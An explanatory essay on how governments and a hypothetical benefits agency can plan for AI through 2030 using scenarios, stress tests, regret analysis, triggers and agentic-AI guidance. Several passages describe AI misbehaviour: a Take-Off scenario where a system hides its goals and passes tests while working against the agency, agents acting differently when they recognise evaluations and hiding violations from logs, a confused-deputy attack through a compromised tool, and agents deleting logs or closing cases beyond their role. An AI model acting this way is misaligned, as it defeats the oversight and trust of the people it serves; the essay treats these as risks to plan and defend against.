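A government can foresee a type of event but prepare for the wrong version of it. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, which happened with Covid-19.

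AI forecasts go out of date quickly. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD and published in February, sets out four scenarios based on information available up to October 2025. In the slowest, progress stalls, and the best systems of mid-2030 succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 4 hours. METR estimated that the best systems could already do 12-hour tasks at that success rate in February 2026. By November, its estimate was about a working week, close to the two days the paper gives for 2030 if progress slows, assuming "two days" means 48 hours of work. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than in the paper's scenario.

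The nine AI experts interviewed for the paper mostly expected progress to slow somewhat or continue at its recent pace until 2030. Some thought AI might surpass people by then, while others doubted it would do so even within decades. The interviews predate METR's 2026 results, but the range of views has not obviously narrowed since. Cotra found within two months that her forecast for 2026 was too cautious, while Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to take decades to transform society.

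The experts agreed more about which abilities would improve first. They expected fast progress in programming, mathematics and well-defined digital work, and slower progress in open-ended tasks that involve a lot of interaction with people. A benefits office might therefore get an excellent form-checking system years before it gets one that can handle a distressed claimant whose documents contradict each other.

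### The UK and OECD scenarios

A scenario describes one plausible future in detail and is used to test plans, not to make predictions. The Government Office for Science built its first set in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. They identified five important and very uncertain factors and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. After they removed the combinations that made no sense, 13 remained, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

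For the June 2026 set, the office rewrote every scenario and split job losses from adoption, which made six factors: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. The five scenarios are:

| Scenario | What the best AI can do by 2030 | What a public service would face |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Clearly defined digital tasks, about as well as a competent assistant, with some human help | Limited adoption, public opposition and a fall in the AI market in 2028 |
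| Open Frontier | Much the same | Cheap models that anyone can download, attacks that outpace defences, considerable job losses |
| Augmented Growth | Most of what a remote worker does, including some projects that take a person a month or longer | Reliable systems, people still involved in most tasks, a shortage of computing power |
| Transformation Economy | Much the same, from 2029 | Two dominant US suppliers and unemployment at recession levels |
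| Take-Off | Virtually all cognitive tasks better than experts, from 2029 | A leading system that hides its own goals, US control over access, even higher unemployment |

The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have almost the same technology but very different consequences, as do Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. An agency that tracks only AI capability would therefore miss much of what separates these scenarios. Even the lowest capability score corresponds to systems much more capable than those of 2026. The scenarios leave out UK government action so that officials can test what their own policies would change.

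The OECD paper focuses on capability. It combines the interviews with published research and extrapolates from how quickly AI has been mastering longer tasks. The table shows the length of task that AI would complete in about half of attempts in mid-2030, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Scenario | Software tasks | Tasks on real websites | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours | 4 minutes | Give detailed instructions and context, and review the results |
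| Progress slows | 2 days | 1 hour | Define tasks clearly and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | 24 days | 14 days | Set broad aims and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Over a month | Over a month | Collaborate where necessary |

An agency that wants AI to fill in forms on other departments' websites should look at the website column, which is far behind the software column in the slower scenarios.

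Small changes in pace account for much of the spread. If task length doubles every seven months, the long-run trend that both reports use, five doublings (a 32-fold increase) take 35 months. They take 63 months if each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last, and 29 months if each takes 10 percent less time.

The paper also describes variations in which abilities improve unevenly. In "Forgetful AI", systems handle long tasks well but struggle to retain anything outside their training data. That would be a serious weakness in a benefits office, where the rules may change every year.

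Neither report assigns probabilities to its scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues consider the evidence too weak to rule any of theirs out, and the Government Office for Science argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. The Office's scenarios also overlap, since the future may mix several or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not add up to 100 percent. Without probabilities, though, readers may settle on the middle scenario or the one that suits their budget. Planners can avoid this by testing each plan against all the scenarios.

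### Stress-testing a plan

In a stress test, officials ask where a draft plan would fail in each scenario, who would be harmed, and which changes would help in more than one scenario. Suppose the benefits agency with 2 million claims a year plans for AI to recommend a decision on every claim by 2030. Under the plan, an AI agent would also make routine changes to records, one company would supply both systems, and the agency would halve its staff.

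| Scenario | Where the plan could fail |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | The agency cuts staff before the system can do their work, or the supplier goes bankrupt in the market fall |
| Open Frontier | Criminals use cheap AI to submit convincing false claims |
| Augmented Growth | Computing power runs short, and staff who depend on AI struggle whenever it fails |
| Transformation Economy | Claims surge as people lose their jobs, and the supplier can raise its prices |
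| Take-Off | The system passes its tests while working against the agency, and staff approve decisions they don't understand |

In the last two scenarios, unemployment reaches recession levels or higher, so the agency would have half its staff when far more people needed it. A plan that covers only the agency's own use of AI would leave out this surge in demand, because it comes from other employers' use of AI.

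The Government Office for Science also recommends testing plans against shocks, such as the failure of a policy that officials expected to work, the end of a trend, or an unexpected event. For the benefits agency, the supplier's safety checks might miss a fault, AI prices might stop falling, or claimants might start using AI agents to write their appeals. If appeals rose from 1 to 5 percent of decisions, the agency would receive 80,000 more a year. At three hours each, handling them would take about 150 full-time staff.

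Officials can also work backward from a goal, which the office calls backcasting. They describe the future they want in 2030 and list what would have to happen each year to reach it. This helps with slow tasks such as cleaning up records, which agencies tend to postpone.

The UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and asked how well the health and care system could deploy AI, govern it and benefit from it. The department kept the three scenarios with the most capable AI and extended them further into the future. It then examined the effects on health services, social care, patients, staff and equality, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists to check whether the results were believable.

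Dropping the slower scenarios let the department concentrate on the decisions it would face if AI became highly capable. But it also made it harder to spot plans that would fail if AI progressed slowly. A hospital that stops training a type of specialist because it expects AI to do the work would look prudent in all three remaining scenarios, but would be short of specialists in the slower Slow Burn scenario. An agency that copies the method should keep at least one slow scenario for any plan that cuts staff or counts on savings.

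### Choosing without probabilities

Robust decision making, which researchers at the US think tank RAND set out in 2003, starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts test the plan against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, change it and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if another plan would do better in any one of them.

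Governments can compare plans by regret, the difference between a plan's result and the best result available in the same future. The table shows invented results for the benefits agency, in millions relative to keeping the manual process, with regret in brackets.

| Plan | AI improves slowly | AI improves fast and stays reliable | AI improves fast but is hard to control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
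| Automate most claims now | −40 (50) | 100 (0) | −120 (120) | 120 |
| Keep the manual process | 0 (10) | 0 (100) | 0 (0) | 100 |
| Expand in steps | 10 (0) | 70 (30) | −20 (20) | 30 |

Expanding in steps is the best plan in only one of the three futures, but in the other two it is at most 30 million worse than the best plan.

The agency can then calculate how likely fast, reliable AI would have to be for another option to be better than expanding in steps. If the other two futures are equally likely, automating now has the highest expected value only when that chance is above about 71 percent, and keeping the manual process does only when it is below about 7 percent. People whose estimates fall between these thresholds can agree to expand in steps even if they disagree about the future.

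The result depends on which futures the analysts include and how bad they assume each one would be. If an out-of-control system could cost the agency 200 million even under the stepwise plan, keeping the manual process would have the smallest maximum regret. Expanding in steps is a robust choice only if each step also limits how much damage the system can do.

### Signposts and triggers

Some decisions can wait until the agency knows more. In the adaptive pathways approach, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described in 2013, planners map out several sequences of actions and work out how long each action will be good enough and which later options it would close off. A coastal town might raise its dyke by half a metre now and buy the land behind it, so it can build a wider dyke if the sea rises faster than expected. Mengesha and colleagues list Dutch flood protection among the fields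 that have adopted this kind of planning.

The approach needs signposts, which are measurable signs of which future is arriving. A trigger is a signpost value, agreed in advance, that requires a specific action. Xavier recommends that public bodies use these "if-then" triggers when uncertainty is high, and that the response be automatic. For example, a certain pattern of incidents would lead to an independent review or the system's suspension.

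A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose the agency needs nine months to hire and train security staff and wants them in place before agents can complete 100-hour tasks. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest estimate, it grows almost sixfold in nine months, so the agency has to start hiring when agents can complete tasks of about 18 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the agency can wait until about 41 hours. Since nobody knows which pace will hold, the earlier trigger is safer when hiring too soon would cost little.

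Mengesha and colleagues point out that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether something has crossed it, can block action altogether. Each trigger therefore needs a named source for the measurement and one person with the authority to respond.

### A benefits agency's plan to 2030

After its stress test, the agency could rewrite its plan in three parts. It would start now on actions that help in all five scenarios:

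- measure the manual baseline every year and keep a private set of test cases
- have staff decide a random share of claims without AI
- strengthen identity checks, since AI helps fraudsters in every scenario
- record which systems can read or change claimants' files, and remove access they don't need
- keep its data in a form that another supplier could use

The agency could get ready for other actions that would be expensive or risky to take now. It could train staff from other departments to decide simple claims, and prepare legal powers to extend existing payments automatically. It could also test a model that runs on the agency's own computers, without moving any work to it, and try out an AI agent on invented records.

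The third part is a short list of triggers:

| Measure | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of difficult test claims that an agent decides correctly without help | At least as high as for experienced staff in two quarterly tests in a row | Head of evaluation, who does not run the AI programme | Start a silent run within 60 days, without giving the agent any power to change records |
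| New claims per week | 25 percent above the seasonal forecast for four weeks | Director of operations | Call in the trained reserve staff, extend existing payments and decide urgent claims first |
| Confirmed attempts by an agent to go beyond its permissions | One | Duty security manager | Disconnect every agent that uses the same model within an hour, and get an outside review before restarting any of them |

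The agency normally receives about 38,500 claims a week. If it has no spare capacity, a 25 percent increase would create a backlog of one normal week's claims by the time the second trigger is reached after four weeks. If the reserve staff need another six weeks to start, the backlog would grow to about 96,000 claims. A two-week threshold would cut that by about 19,000, but brief increases would set it off more often.

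The plan also needs a deadline for revising its assumptions if AI improves more slowly than expected. For instance, if no agent has reached the first threshold by the end of 2028, the finance director would remove the expected savings from the 2030 budget. Otherwise the agency might keep cutting posts to prepare for a system that never arrives.

The third trigger would be least reliable in Take-Off, the scenario where it is most needed, because the leading system conceals its aims, incidents look isolated and fixes appear to work. The agency therefore has to limit what agents may do from the start, rather than wait for a warning.

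### What governments would need in a crisis

A benefits agency can prepare for a surge in claims, but it can't track down a dangerous AI system or order a data centre to shut it off. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way for governments to work out which abilities like these they need, adapted from capability-based planning. Defence and emergency planners use that method to list what they must be able to do across many situations, instead of preparing in detail for the most likely one.

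They begin with scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. Within each class they choose three yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations, because an unplanned collection can be lopsided. Of 15 national planning scenarios the US government used in the 2000s, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities drawn from them.

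Each government capability combines an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario:

1. Does the scenario call for it?
2. Could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation?
3. Would the response fail without it?

Each capability is scored on two three-point scales, one for how much it would help and one for how much harm it might do to others. A government can apply different rules to the same scores. It might choose capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, or those that are indispensable in the worst scenarios.

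The pilot covered 13 of 65 government capabilities. All but one of the 13 generally needed advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, with no substitute for any, so a government with only 11 of those 12 might still fail. Getting institutions to act together and coordinating with other countries ranked near the top under most ranking rules. But under a rule that counted only decisive actions, containing a deployed model ranked first and getting institutions to act together ranked almost last.

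The pilot demonstrates the method more than it provides evidence about any government. The research team assigned the ratings, with at most two for each capability, and considers the specific rankings tentative. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the more severe one, which probably made improvisation look harder. The ratings also assume a generic competent government, so they do not show which capabilities any actual government has. Completing the grid would require rating 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios, or 1,820 pairs, with several experts rating each pair. The method does not specify when a government should act, so it would also need triggers for action.

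Two of the team's recommendations require few enough resources to be worth following even if the rankings change. Governments can decide now which institution would lead in each type of AI crisis, and check whether that institution has working contacts at AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators. Such contacts might have sped up OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal breach.

### Late adoption and a weakened state

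Vaintrob considers how to prepare in case the US government keeps adopting AI slowly. One possibility is the late rush described earlier. To prepare for it, Vaintrob suggests assembling teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow at short notice, writing procedures for installing systems quickly but as safely as possible, and continuously testing current products so that agencies buying in a hurry have some evidence to guide their choices. Outsiders could do much of this work if the government doesn't.

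The benefits agency could apply the same idea on a small scale. It would be much better placed to follow a minister's order to introduce an agent within a month if it already had a tested product, a list of permissions and a trained team. This preparation might also make such an order more likely, because it makes rapid adoption look easier. The agency can reduce that risk by stating in the plan which tests must be run regardless of the deadline.

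Vaintrob's other contingency is a collapse of state capacity that leaves the federal government largely ineffective and unable to respond to severe dangers from AI. The proposed backstops include independent auditors of AI systems, governance bodies in countries such as the UK or the Netherlands, and direct work with AI companies on their safety procedures. Private or foreign organisations might also take over some key government functions.

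Vaintrob considers both contingencies worryingly likely but gives no estimate for either. The backstops for a collapse are harder to defend than those for a rush, because citizens can vote out a government that handles a crisis badly but not a private auditor or another country's regulator. A substitute that works well could also weaken the case for repairing the public body it replaced. Independent auditors are the least troubling of these proposals, because a functioning government could use them too.

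### When AI agents do the work

A system that only recommends decisions can do little harm until staff act on its recommendations. An AI agent can send letters, change records or make payments itself, so its permissions matter as much as its accuracy.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives an example. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments with the agent's permissions. Nobody notices for some time, because the actions look legitimate in the logs. The agencies call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with few permissions gets an agent with more permissions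 to act for them.

An agent can also do damage by following instructions too literally. In another of the guidance's examples, an employee asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to and nothing checks whether the employee is authorised to request that. Governments can address this by giving each agent only the access it needs for its task and checking its permission every time it acts, instead of once when it starts.

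Each agent also needs its own identity. If several agents share a password or use an employee's account, investigators can't tell which agent or person changed a file. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), for agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales, calls for each agent to have a named owner and, ideally, a unique identity. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* adds that an agency should pause an agent when its owner leaves, unless someone else formally takes over. Without such a rule, an agent could keep changing records for months after the only person who understood it had moved to another department.

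An agent's speed makes ordinary supervision difficult. At one change a second, an agent makes 3,600 changes an hour. If an officer needs two minutes to check each one, the agency would need 120 officers to keep up. Limiting the agent's speed is often more practical. If staff take half an hour to notice a fault, an agent limited to 100 changes an hour can damage 50 records, compared with 1,800 at full speed. The agency gives up some of the time it hoped to save, but it can raise the limit as evidence of the agent's reliability improves.

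The Canadian guide organises its advice around two principles, bounded autonomy and recoverability. Bounded autonomy means strictly limiting an agent's data, tools and actions, and allowing it only to read and draft wherever possible. Recoverability means that staff can stop the agent and restore a safe state, using a switch outside the agent's control and logs it cannot alter. In one of the guide's cases, an agent that should only draft replies begins closing people's requests during a busy period. Because the team has prepared for this, the system pauses the agent, alerts staff and lets them reopen the affected cases.

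Australia's Digital Transformation Agency issued similar requirements for federal agencies in June 2026. Its *Agentic AI addendum* requires them to assign responsibility for each AI agent and to make people accountable for the resulting decisions. The addendum also expects that agents will negotiate with other agents, including those of outside organisations. A benefits agency's AI agent might one day deal with a claimant's agent, and the agency would then have to check whether the claimant had authorised that agent.

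Governments do not yet agree on how far agencies should go in using AI agents. The cyber security agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian guide is less strict. It says an agent could check whether applications are complete and meet the eligibility rules, retrieve the relevant files and make recommendations, as long as officials make the decisions. A benefits agency might therefore let agents read some claimants' files if it followed the Canadian guide, but would not if it followed the security agencies' advice.

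The stricter advice is the better starting point for systems that hold medical or financial records, because an agency can't take back leaked information. In a passage quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*, the security agencies advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" before efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

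### When tests become less informative

The approach to pilots in the earlier sections assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1 percent of real cases, but recognises 90 percent of test cases as tests and follows the rule in all of those. In a test of 1,000 cases, it would break the rule about once instead of about ten times. There is a 37 percent chance that it would not break the rule at all and the agency would miss the problem.

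Adding more test cases of the same kind helps little if the agent can tell that they are tests too. The agency should make tests harder to tell apart from real work, for example by using complete recent files in the same software that staff use. It can also compare how often the agent breaks rules in tests and in its live logs. If the agent breaks them much more often in live use, the test results are misleading. But a sufficiently capable system might hide a violation from the logs, so a clean record is not a good reason to remove the limits on its permissions.

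Tests also become less useful when a system is better at the work than the people who mark it. Suppose reviewers get 5 percent of yes-or-no decisions wrong, an agent gets 1 percent wrong, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 5.9 percent of cases, and the reviewer will be wrong in about five of every six disagreements. If the agency treats the reviewers' answers as correct, it will measure the agent's error rate as 5.9 percent, slightly worse than the reviewers' true rate of 5 percent. If a new version makes twice as many mistakes, the measured rate will rise only to 6.8 percent, which the agency could easily dismiss as chance.

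The agency can get more from its reviewers by having several of them study a few cases at length, particularly those where they disagree with the agent. It can also ask the agent to cite the document and rule behind each decision, so that reviewers can check it faster. Appeals and later corrections provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers.

For some tasks, the agency may eventually have no good way to check an AI agent's work. The Government Office for Science expects AI's performance and safety to become harder to evaluate as systems improve. In one of its example shocks, agreed safety checks fail because nobody can evaluate general intelligence across every use. If the agency can no longer tell good work from bad, it should stop extending the agent's powers, even if the agent seems to be doing well. Some useful work may go undone as a result.

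### Whether this is too speculative

Critics can reasonably object that an agency with a backlog of unpaid claims should not hold workshops about superintelligence. Nobody can check a 2030 scenario today, and an official could use an alarming one to justify almost any budget or ban. Xavier also rejects broad restrictions based only on speculative claims, although he wants governments to act before they have proof of every risk.

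If ten officials spend two days on a stress test, they use about 150 hours, enough for reviewers to check around 640 claims at 14 minutes each. A full version of the capability exercise would take far more time from people with scarce skills, so a small council would do better to adapt a larger agency's plan than to write its own scenarios.

But most of what the benefits agency would do now is useful even if AI never improves again. It needs a measured baseline to judge the tools it already has, and a fallback in case a current supplier fails. Trained reserve staff would help in an ordinary recession. The objection is stronger against expensive measures that would help in only one scenario, but the agency can delay those until the trigger for them is met.

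For measures that can't wait, the agency can use the cost-loss rule, which is to act when the expected loss prevented is greater than the cost. A reserve arrangement that costs 300,000 a year and would prevent a loss of 10 million is worth having if the chance of needing it is above 3 percent a year. People who disagree about superintelligence may still agree that a recession, a cyberattack or the loss of a supplier is more likely than that.
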